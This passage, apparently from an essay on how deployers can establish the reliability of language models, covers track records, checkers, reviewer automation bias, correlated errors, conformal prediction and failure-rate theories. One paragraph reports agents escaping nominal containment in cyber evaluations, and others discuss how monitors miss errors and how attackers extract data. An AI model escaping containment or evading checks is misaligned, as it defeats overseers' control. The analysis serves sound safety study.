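Goldman's coffee drinker could expect another good cup only if she kept the same machine. A drug is easier to keep constant than a language model. Lithium is the same substance today as it was in the trials, but developers often replace their models, and a deployer who uses one over the internet may get a new version under the old name. The hospital's 1,000 marked answers may therefore come from a model it no longer uses, and, as Schneider argued, a good record for one version does not automatically transfer to the next. Ferrario and colleagues raise the same issue for records of people working with AI, and note that researchers have a poor understanding of how stable those records are when the system changes.

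A regulator also approves a drug for a particular condition, and the label lists the dose and the types of patients who should not take it. Doctors can prescribe it for something else, but they know when they are doing so. The nurse can ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything, and nothing on the screen shows that the hospital's 97% comes mostly from questions about adults.

Some critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argue that the results of drug trials carry over to ordinary practice better than those of machine learning tests, since a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. They cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Another critic says that a doctor can decline to prescribe lithium to a patient unlike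 those in the trials, but cannot see what an opaque program took into account.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can compare her patient with the people in the program's training data, just as she would with the participants in a trial. They add that explaining an output does not guarantee that the program will work elsewhere, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. Their reply is convincing for an eye-disease program whose developers describe their data, but less helpful for a general language model. The training text probably contains a lot about four-year-olds and antibiotics, but the nurse can infer very little from that about whether the dose on her screen is correct.

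### How far the replies go

A reliabilist can limit the claim to a particular task. Ferrario and colleagues define reliability relative to a stated task, and they want developers to report errors for each subgroup because a good average can hide poor results in one of them. They also mention "do-not-use" triggers. The hospital could block questions about children's doses and state that the model is for adult medicine only. The model's record on the remaining questions would be 98.4%. These limits would work somewhat like a drug label, as long as the software could recognise a question about a child when the nurse didn't mention an age.

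Narrowing works for groups that somebody has already identified, but the other 15 errors may form a cluster too. If they all came from 40 questions about patients with kidney disease, the model's success rate on those questions would be only 62.5%, and a hospital that had never separated them would still quote 98.4%. Ferrario and colleagues concede more generally that a person can't tell from measures of past performance whether to rely on the output in front of them.

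Deployers can deal with updates by retesting after each one, if they know it has happened and have time for the work. A pharmacist who spends three minutes on each answer needs 50 hours to mark 1,000. Smaller tests take less time but miss more. A 50-question test, for example, would often miss a fall in accuracy on a topic from 70% to 60%. A contract that keeps the version fixed would help more than frequent retesting, at least until the developer withdrew that version.

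The best answer to the reference-class problem comes from Durán's indicators for subject knowledge and social scrutiny. Pharmacists know that children's doses need special care, so they would have asked for a separate figure for children before anyone saw the results. Local experts can also notice when a record from one place does not hold in another. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. It was reported to be successful in the United States, but its outputs in South Korea and Denmark often differed from the local doctors' judgements.

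But pharmacists know which questions are medically difficult, and a model may make mistakes on other kinds. It might do worse when the weight comes after the drug's name, for instance, and no pharmacist would think to test those questions separately. Some researchers look for such groups of questions by measuring what each task demands of a model. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two hospitals could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the model was reliable.

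A track record is enough when the model stays the same, the questions are numerous and alike, and experts have identified the groups that need their own accuracy figures. Routine questions about common adult medicines could meet those conditions. A nurse with an unusual question has only an average from other people's questions, so she would do better to ask a pharmacist to check the model's answer.

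## The case for trusting the checks around a model

If a pharmacist checks every dose a model recommends before a nurse gives it, the hospital does not need to predict which doses will be wrong, only to know that the pharmacist will notice. On this view, the deployer trusts the model and its checks as one system, and does not need to explain the model's failures as long as the checks catch them in time. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) takes a similar position. It sorts the failures of language-model applications into fifteen types and treats them as a problem in the design of the whole system, which better prompts or more training alone cannot solve.

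Computer networks already work like this. They lose some of the data packets they carry, and nobody predicts which ones. The receiving computer detects a gap, and the sender resends the missing packet.

A deployer can choose among several kinds of check. Software can run tests on an answer or verify a formal proof of it. A person or a second model can review it. The system can also abstain when its confidence is low, either by giving no answer or by passing the case to a person.

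### What a checker achieves

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. The deployer releases everything the checker doesn't flag. The last column of the table shows what happens if the checker shares the model's blind spots and catches only half of the errors.

| | No checker | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 50% of errors |
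|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs released | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Good outputs released | 950 | 902.5 | 902.5 |
| Share of released outputs that are wrong | 5% | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| Outputs flagged | 0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |

The good checker cuts the error rate to about a ninth of what it was, but somebody has to handle the 92.5 outputs it flags, just over half of which are false alarms. The error rate with the poor checker is nearly five times as high. The deployer may not notice the difference, because a drop from 92 flags to 72 could also mean that the model made fewer mistakes.

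The deployer therefore also has to know how often the checker misses errors, which kinds it misses, and whether that will still be true next month. Experts could mark all 1,000 outputs to find out, but only the 50 wrong ones provide evidence about missed errors. If the checker caught 45 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, which puts the error rate after checking between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Planting extra errors would give more data, but they may be easier to spot than the model's own.

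Checks are still useful despite this objection. Even the poor checker nearly halves the error rate, and the deployer doesn't need to predict any failures to get that benefit. But the benefit depends on how well the checker does on the outputs the model got wrong, and a checker with an excellent overall record can still do badly on those.

### Human reviewers

People can be good checkers. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a fall of nearly 90%, about the same as for the better checker in the table. Omissions may be harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't on the page.

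Reviewers also differ in what they catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts written by a language model. The audit found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, but the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing their own notes left out the same items 58% of the time, so the omissions may not have mattered much.

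The more worrying evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

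The AI in this experiment was fictitious, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 12 cases in 40, so the percentages don't transfer directly to practice. But similar effects have been found with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less-experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

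People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations from the AI don't consistently help, the paper adds, and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. This is a problem for deployers, who most need reviewers on the difficult cases. And if a run of correct answers makes reviewers less watchful, improving a model could weaken the check on it.

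A hospital can't easily tell from its records whether physicians are reviewing AI-written notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians left 143 of 960 AI-written clinic notes unedited. Those notes may have needed no changes, or nobody may have read them closely. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so "a doctor reviews every note" describes very different checks. A reviewer who works out a dose before looking at the model's answer wouldn't be swayed by it, but the model would then save little time.

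### A second model as reviewer

A second model costs less than a pharmacist and can review every output, but it helps only when it gets right what the first model got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

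When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, the models' shared mistakes distorted the grades. The judge accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It also rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong, so it understated the accuracy of stronger models. A deployer who uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should therefore expect both missed errors and false alarms.

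Voting among models has the same problem. A majority of five runs raised accuracy from 80% to 94% for a model whose failures were independent, but different models' failures are not independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had already found that all 37 models answered 160 of a benchmark's roughly 12,000 questions wrong, so no vote among them could have got those questions right.

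*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on copies of the same model. It reports an experiment of 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another and ordinary software marked the results. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Pan and colleagues cite the paper as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of components.

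Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad first step makes the second harder. But in another arrangement, agents never saw each other's work, and when they ran the same model, they still failed together on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If each agent failed on 38% of tasks, roughly this model's rate in the main experiment, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 23% of those tasks.

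Now put two copies of the good checker in a row. Each misses 5 of the 50 errors. If their misses were independent, about half an error would get past both. If the misses overlap as much as the agents' failures did, about 4.5 errors get past both, and the second copy adds almost nothing. (The agents were doing a task and not checking one, so this is only a rough guide.)

Switching one agent to a different model reduced the association between failures in all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried. Choosing a model from a different company made no consistent further difference. They also show how to avoid assuming independence by measuring how often components succeed together and calculating the lowest overall reliability that fits. The reliability a deployer can guarantee this way may be well below the actual figure. Four agents all succeeded together on 53% of tasks, but measurements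 of single agents and pairs supported a guarantee of only 25%. Adding measurements of every group of three raised it to 41%.

A checker may do better with information that the model's memory lacks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better individual models or grounding (tying answers to source texts) over consensus. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small programs a reference text and had them check whether it supported each claim in an answer. These programs matched or beat large language models at scoring the claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

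### Abstention and conformal prediction

Abstention uses the model's own confidence as the check, so its benefit depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the deployer sends a person the 200 of the 1,000 outputs that the model is least confident about. If 40 of the 50 errors are among them, only 10 of the remaining 800 outputs are wrong, or 1.25%. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, about 10 of the errors are among them, and the error rate in the remaining outputs stays at about 5%.

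The deployer also has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with a guarantee, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

1. Set aside 99 questions with known answers, which played no part in building the system. This is the held-out set.
2. Give each question a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
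3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

The remaining options include the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. If the new question is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the first 90 places are within the threshold. In general, with n held-out cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

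A deployer could let the model answer when one option remains and pass the question to a person when several do. However, the 90% guarantee (known as coverage) is an average over all questions, so fewer than 90% of the single-option answers may be right. Coverage can also be lower for some types of question. For example, if one question in ten is about a child, coverage could be 95% on adult medicine and 45% on children's doses and still average 90%.

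Free text has no short list of options to keep or discard. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) solved this by deleting claims. The system splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for instance by generating five more answers and counting how many repeat it. For every held-out answer, people mark the claims true or false, and the system finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true ones. It then picks a threshold from these cut-offs, as in step 3, and deletes any claim in a new answer that scores below it. With a 90% target, at least 90% of the shortened answers should contain no false claim.

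A test of this filtering on GPT-4, then a leading model, used 50 requests from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of the model's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose from 78% to 93%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at The Globe and Mail. With only 25 requests to set the threshold, though, the results varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

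Deleting claims can leave an answer with little or no content. Chen and colleagues found that high targets produced many empty answers, which the usual measure counts as fully correct. Deleting one step of a mathematical argument can also leave later steps without support, a problem that *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead favours whole answers in which the system has high confidence, and lets the system abstain. At the same target, this method gave more useful answers than deleting claims afterwards.

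The guarantee also requires the new case and the held-out cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Changing a model's settings can break this condition. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and eight small models the same and changed only the temperature and the precision of each model's stored numbers. On one difficult benchmark with a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold came from the settings in use. When it came from other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

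The customer-service system with four possible next tokens shows how this can happen. At a temperature of 1, escalating the case has a probability of 20%, which passes the 15% cut-off. At 0.5, its probability falls to about 9%, so the system discards it, although the customer's request is the same. Other combinations of settings reduced coverage less, and some gave more coverage than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that using the largest threshold from all the settings restores the guarantee for each of them but leaves more options to choose from.

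Chen and colleagues found similar failures with free text. Thresholds based on GPT-4's claims often missed the target for answers by other models, especially in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the held-out set raised accuracy again but left many more answers empty.

Conformal prediction is a proven theory of how a check behaves, but it relies on the same assumption that made a track record hard to interpret, which is that new questions are similar to earlier ones. A hospital that sets its threshold using questions about adults has no guarantee for questions about a four-year-old.

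### Checks with a theory of their own

Some checks can be trusted even on cases unlike those they were tested on. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. This is a theory of the checker's reliability, and a single accepted proof of a falsehood would refute it. The theory covers untested cases, so it holds under distribution shift, and the deployer can replace the model without retesting the checker. A worse model only wastes time, because the checker rejects more of its proofs.

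The proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement of the theorem. If the model translated the user's question wrongly, a valid proof may answer a different question. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, although the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Comparable checks exist wherever software can decide whether an answer meets a complete definition of correctness. Software can substitute a solution back into an equation, look for clashes in a timetable, or verify a program against a formal specification. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs someone chose, and the tests themselves can be wrong. Summaries, diagnoses and legal advice usually have no complete definition of correctness to check against.

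Agents fall somewhere in between. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that formal verification doesn't transfer directly to them, because their instructions are in ordinary language and their behaviour varies from run to run. But software can check individual actions, for example by blocking a booking change until the agent has completed the identity check. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted account. The agent must also be unable to get round these restrictions. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents escaped their nominal containment and affected real systems, though the ordinary safeguards had been reduced or switched off.

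Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. The airline could have prevented this by having software insert its policy word for word. But the model would still have to recognise which policy a customer needs, even if he writes only that he has to fly home because his grandmother has died.

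## What a theory of reliability would have to contain

Checks reduce how much a deployer needs to know about a model's failures, but someone still has to know which failures the checks will miss. The fourth view is that researchers already have parts of a theory that could help and are adding to them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) claims to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, even on benchmarks not used to build the predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on reliability for each task from how much the context reveals about the right output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging.

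Even if all these candidates were right, an airline might still not know how often its refund chatbot will fail next month. To judge them, we need to decide what a theory of reliability should contain.

### The reliability triangle

Pan and colleagues consider a reliability claim valid only if it has a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an invented example of a reliability claim. A company's model answers questions about bills but can't change anyone's account. It fails if it gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account details, or falsely reports that it has resolved the problem. The claim covers one conversation about a billing dispute, with this company's customers and this version of the service. The company will accept the system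 only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail. If tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the system yet, because the bound is above 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. With 27 failures in 1,500, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the bound would drop just below 2.5%.

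If the definition of failure is vague, the choice of what to count can change the measured failure rate more than any amount of testing. If another 10% of conversations end with the model passing the customer to a clerk, counting those as failures raises the rate from 1.8% to 11.8%.

The operating conditions have to include how often each kind of request occurs, since the mix affects the overall rate, as it did on the children's ward. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Researchers also found that an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, had scores that differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. Zhao notes that this doesn't establish how often the variation causes failures in use, which depends on the formats people choose.

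Evidence has to include the number of uses as well as the number of failures. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove so much further that Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Collections of AI incidents usually have no equivalent of mileage, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers still lack a repository that records both agents' failures in the field and how much people used the agents.

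### From a measurement to a theory

A claim with all three corners may still be only a measurement of the cases in the test. To count as a full theory of reliability, an account should also provide:

1. numerical predictions for untested inputs
2. how far one failure makes others more likely
3. how severe the failures will be
4. what happens when the model or its tools change
5. where the account stops applying.

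The predictions have to be numerical because a warning that the model "may struggle with unusual requests" is compatible with almost any result. They also have to be detailed enough for the decision. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this average barely helps predict its success on a particular question, even one known to be very easy. Knowing the subject may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that performance varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset.

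Whether failures are independent can matter as much as how often they occur. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations a day and 1% of them fail. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten a day, and one employee can correct them. If they all come from a faulty policy document that the model retrieves on one day in ten, there will be 100 failures on that day and none on the others. The average is still ten a day, but one employee cannot correct 100 failures in a day.

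Dependence also makes evidence weaker than it looks. Suppose 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 responses each, and the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.2. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the 2,000 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, so they provide only as much evidence as about 417 independent responses. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in the Californian data. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, but once they allowed for the extra variation between months, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

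To account for severity, Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues use the same product, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.01, as one that commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Few deployers would consider an agent that sometimes sorts a list wrongly as bad as one that occasionally deletes a database. Rabanser and colleagues keep this measure out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare catastrophes, but the measure is itself an average. A theory should therefore give a separate violation rate for each level of severity.

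The fourth requirement, which may be the hardest to meet, is that a theory predict the effect of a change to the system before anyone retests it. It might predict, for example, that a new version will do as well as the old one on refunds but worse on group bookings. Pan and colleagues instead measure the effect of a repair, such as retraining or a change of policy, by comparing failures before and after it. Prediction would be especially valuable for systems that modify themselves, since they have no fixed configuration to test. A more modest account could at least list the changes that invalidate its predictions. Zhao's list includes changes to the prompt, the documents that the model retrieves and the mix of users. It also includes a change in who or what marks the answers, because a stricter marker can raise the measured failure rate of a service that hasn't changed.

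A theory that states where it stops applying is easier to use and harder to excuse after a wrong prediction. If its supporters can exclude any awkward case afterwards, no evidence can count against it. Simon and colleagues also want a theory of learning to state what it cannot describe.

### Theories in other fields

Other fields have useful theories of failure that don't all predict the same kind of thing.

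| | Life table | Metal-fatigue curve | Weather forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Share of an age group that will die within a year | Number of load cycles before a part breaks | Chance of rain in one place on one day |
| What it starts from | Age and sex | Size of the load | Current state of the atmosphere |
| Knowledge of causes | None needed | Partial | Extensive |
| Where it breaks down | Epidemics, unusual groups | Corrosion, different metals | More than about two weeks ahead |

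An insurer with 10,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of dying this year should expect about 100 deaths, and will usually see between 80 and 120. It can set its prices without knowing who will die or why. But the calculation assumes that the deaths are independent, so it can fail in an epidemic.

A fatigue curve goes further because it relates failure to a quantity that engineers can control. Engineers load metal samples repeatedly until the samples break, and often fit the results with N = C/Sᵐ, where N is the number of cycles, S is the size of the load, and C and m are constants. For many welded steel joints, they take m to be 3, so halving the load makes the joint last eight times as many cycles. Engineers know that repeated loading makes cracks grow, but they still need the broken samples to fit the curve.

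Weather forecasters assign probabilities to single events. One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but a long record can show that such forecasts are badly calibrated.

Any of these would be progress for language models. Even the equivalent of a life table would be difficult to compile, because reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was acceptable in a way they wouldn't about whether a person has died. Zhao compares coin tosses, safety software, image classifiers, self-driving cars and language-model services, and concludes that the concepts of reliability still apply but the modelling gets much harder. Unlike coin tosses, which are independent, each reply in a conversation affects the next.

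### What each use needs

Someone who drafts emails with a model and reads every word before sending needs at most a failure rate, to decide whether the drafts save time. A company that uses one to sort 100,000 support messages a day needs a failure rate for each type of message and some idea of how failures cluster. If a misdirected message wastes only a few minutes, the company doesn't need to know which individual messages will be misdirected.

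A software team that gives an agent longer and longer jobs needs something like a fatigue curve, showing how the chance of failure changes with the length of the job. The simplest candidate assumes that each step fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, 18% of 20-step jobs fail and 33% of 40-step jobs do. Real agents may fail less often than this because they sometimes correct their own mistakes, or more often because they sometimes build on them.

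A hospital that lets a model answer some of its nurses' questions and sends the rest to a pharmacist has to decide case by case, so it needs to predict whether the model's answer to each question will be correct or safe. It doesn't have to predict the answer itself, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that doing so would be less practical.

An agent that acts unsupervised needs the most complete theory. The deployer has to know the risk and how bad the outcome could be before each action, because afterwards it may be too late. Pan and colleagues recommend requiring human confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field.

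None of these uses strictly requires knowledge of the mechanism. But when a failure is so rare that bounding its rate with 3/n would take millions of tests, or when the model changes every few months, a well-tested account of the mechanism might be the only good reason to expect the next use to be safe.

### Testing a candidate

In a fair test of a theory of reliability, researchers write down a probability of failure for each new task before they run the model, so that nobody can adjust the predictions later. The tasks should come from a new domain, and the model should be one that the researchers didn't use to develop the theory. Otherwise the theory may describe only the quirks of one benchmark or one model.

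*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets up part of such a test. Its predictors are trained on a model's results on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and then forecast the same model's results on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks. But each predictor is paired with one model, so the test does not cover whether a predictor trained on one model works for the next.

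The predictions should also beat those of somebody who knows only the average failure rate. A common way to compare them is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the predicted probability that task i fails, and oᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. Exaggerating a probability worsens the expected score. If the true probability is 10% and the forecaster states q, the expected score is 0.09 + (q − 0.1)², which is lowest when q is 10%.

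Suppose that a model fails on 10% of tasks. A forecaster who gives 10% for every task gets

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

Suppose an account correctly divides the tasks into two halves, one failing at 2% and the other at 18%. The halves score 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, which average 0.0836, an improvement of only 7%. But in 1,000 tasks, the safer half contains about 10 of the 100 failures, so the deployer can release those 500 outputs at a failure rate of 2% and have a person deal with the rest.

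A different account might identify 5% of tasks that always fail, and give the other 95% the same failure rate of about 5.3%. It scores much better, but a deployer who can tolerate a failure rate of at most 2% can't use it to find any acceptable tasks.

| Account | Brier score | Improvement on the average | Tasks released at a failure rate of 2% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every task | 0.09 | – | None |
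| Halves at 2% and 18% | 0.0836 | 7% | 50% |
| 5% certain to fail, the rest at 5.3% | 0.0474 | 47% | None |

A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a useful theory, and a test should report both the score and the theory's usefulness. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure usefulness by the share of inputs that a predictor can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. In their illustration, a system with 50% accuracy does better on this measure than one with 66%, because its predictor is much better at separating the inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong.

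It also helps to know why a score is poor. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) separates calibration error from resolution, a measure of discrimination. In the two-halves example, the calibration error is zero and the resolution is 0.0064, which accounts for the whole improvement from 0.09 to 0.0836. Sometimes a score is poor because no better forecast is possible. If a model has an 80% chance of success on every task, like model B earlier, the best achievable score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the score for predicting the average. Repeated runs can distinguish this case from one in which the theory has missed a pattern.

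### The objection from unlimited inputs

Some people may doubt that a theory of a language model's reliability is possible, because the model accepts any text. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models have no specification to verify them against, and no single task or distribution of inputs on which to judge them.

Forecasters make useful forecasts even though the atmosphere can be in infinitely many states, so an unlimited number of inputs can't be the whole problem. Language models, like the software that Littlewood and Strigini discussed, also lack an accepted measure of the stress that an input places on the system. That is a good reason to doubt that a theory covering every use will arrive soon, but it doesn't rule out a theory for some uses.

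*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes looking for a "validity envelope", the conditions under which a system will predictably work. Formally, this is the largest part of the system's expected use where average performance is good enough and a predictor can forecast success with a small enough error. A translation service's envelope could include business letters in French but leave out poetry.

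Someone still has to specify which inputs are permitted. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls these the "operational design domain" and warns that specifying it is often difficult. A request for a cake recipe is clearly outside the domain of a chatbot that fixes internet connections. A question about a slow video call is harder to place, since the cause could be the connection or the customer's old laptop.

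The system also has to stay inside the boundary. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific job would refuse unrelated requests, and found that even the best fell far short of doing so reliably. Adding reminders to the prompt improved refusals substantially. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) sets a formal upper limit on the probability that a model will produce any given off-topic text. Because the limit applies to each text separately, many unlikely texts could still add up to a real chance of an off-topic answer. An answer can also be on topic but wrong, so the deployer needs a theory of failures inside the domain as well.

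A theory based on ordinary use will not cover attackers either. Zhao points out that attackers can choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so those inputs need not be as frequent as they are in ordinary use. A bank might be able to predict how often its chatbot will mislead customers, but not how often a determined thief could get it to disclose an account number.

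## Estimating failure rates, including failures too rare to see in tests

Suppose an airline tests its refund chatbot on 1,000 customer messages and finds no false promises. By the 3/n bound, the airline can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but that still allows for up to 300 failures in the next 100,000 messages. The airline would like a closer estimate that also applies to next month's messages. Some statistical methods try to provide one by combining test results with information about how people will use the model. Others measure how close the model came to failing on each test input.

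### Weighting test results by expected use

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from software reliability engineering. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates the chance that a model will complete the next n tasks without a failure. It starts from an operational profile, which lists the kinds of task that users will bring and how common each kind will be. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of use, and the model succeeds on a share θᵢ of those tasks, then

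p = Σ wᵢθᵢ

R(n) = pⁿ

Here p is the chance of success on the next task and R(n) is the chance of n successes in a row, assuming the tasks are independent. Since nobody knows p exactly, the method averages pⁿ over the plausible values of p.

The weights can change the estimate a lot. The uneven GPT-4o reading scores that Zhao cites match those in these experiments. GPT-4o got 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading tests. If RACE-H questions make up 10% of use and BoolQ questions the rest, its overall success rate on reading is about 87%. If RACE-H questions make up 90%, it is about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change in use lowers its rate only from 89% to 85%. A deployer who doesn't know what users will ask can therefore predict Sonnet's reliability much better than GPT-4o's.

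Some kinds of task will have few test results. HIP-LLM assumes that a model's success rates on related kinds, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, tend to be similar, so results on one kind inform the estimate for the other. It treats distant subjects, such as coding and law, as independent. Let μ be the typical success rate in a subject and ν the strength of the resemblance between its kinds of task. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a kind with C successes in N tests is

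(C + μν)/(N + ν)

In effect, the estimate includes ν extra tests with a success rate of μ. The hospital in the earlier example had only ten questions about children's doses that left out the child's weight, and the model got two right. If μ is 80% and ν is 5, the estimate rises from 20% to 40%. If ν is 30, it rises to 65%. The higher estimate is an improvement if the eight wrong answers were bad luck, but it hides a serious problem if those questions are harder. HIP-LLM estimates μ and ν from the data, so a subject whose kinds of task clearly differ should get a low ν. But the experiments had only two kinds of task in each subject, which is very little evidence about how similar a subject's kinds of task are.

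The method also needs a prior. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the prior can supply most of an observer's confidence, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors and report the range of results. In one of their examples, an assessor believes before testing that a model succeeds 80% to 90% of the time, and gives this belief about as much weight as 30 to 100 tests. If the model then succeeds on 35 of 50 tasks, the formula above gives estimates from 74% to 83%, which still depend heavily on the assessor's prior belief. If it succeeds on 3,500 of 5,000, the estimates range only from 70.1% to 70.4%.

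Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They estimated the chance of success on the next task at about 80% to 87%. At those rates, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 11% to 25%. They ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, GPT-4o close behind, and Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini below them.

However, their own accuracy figures do not support this ranking. They had no data on real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its number of questions. The last two rows of the table show the published accuracies weighted this way.

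| | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
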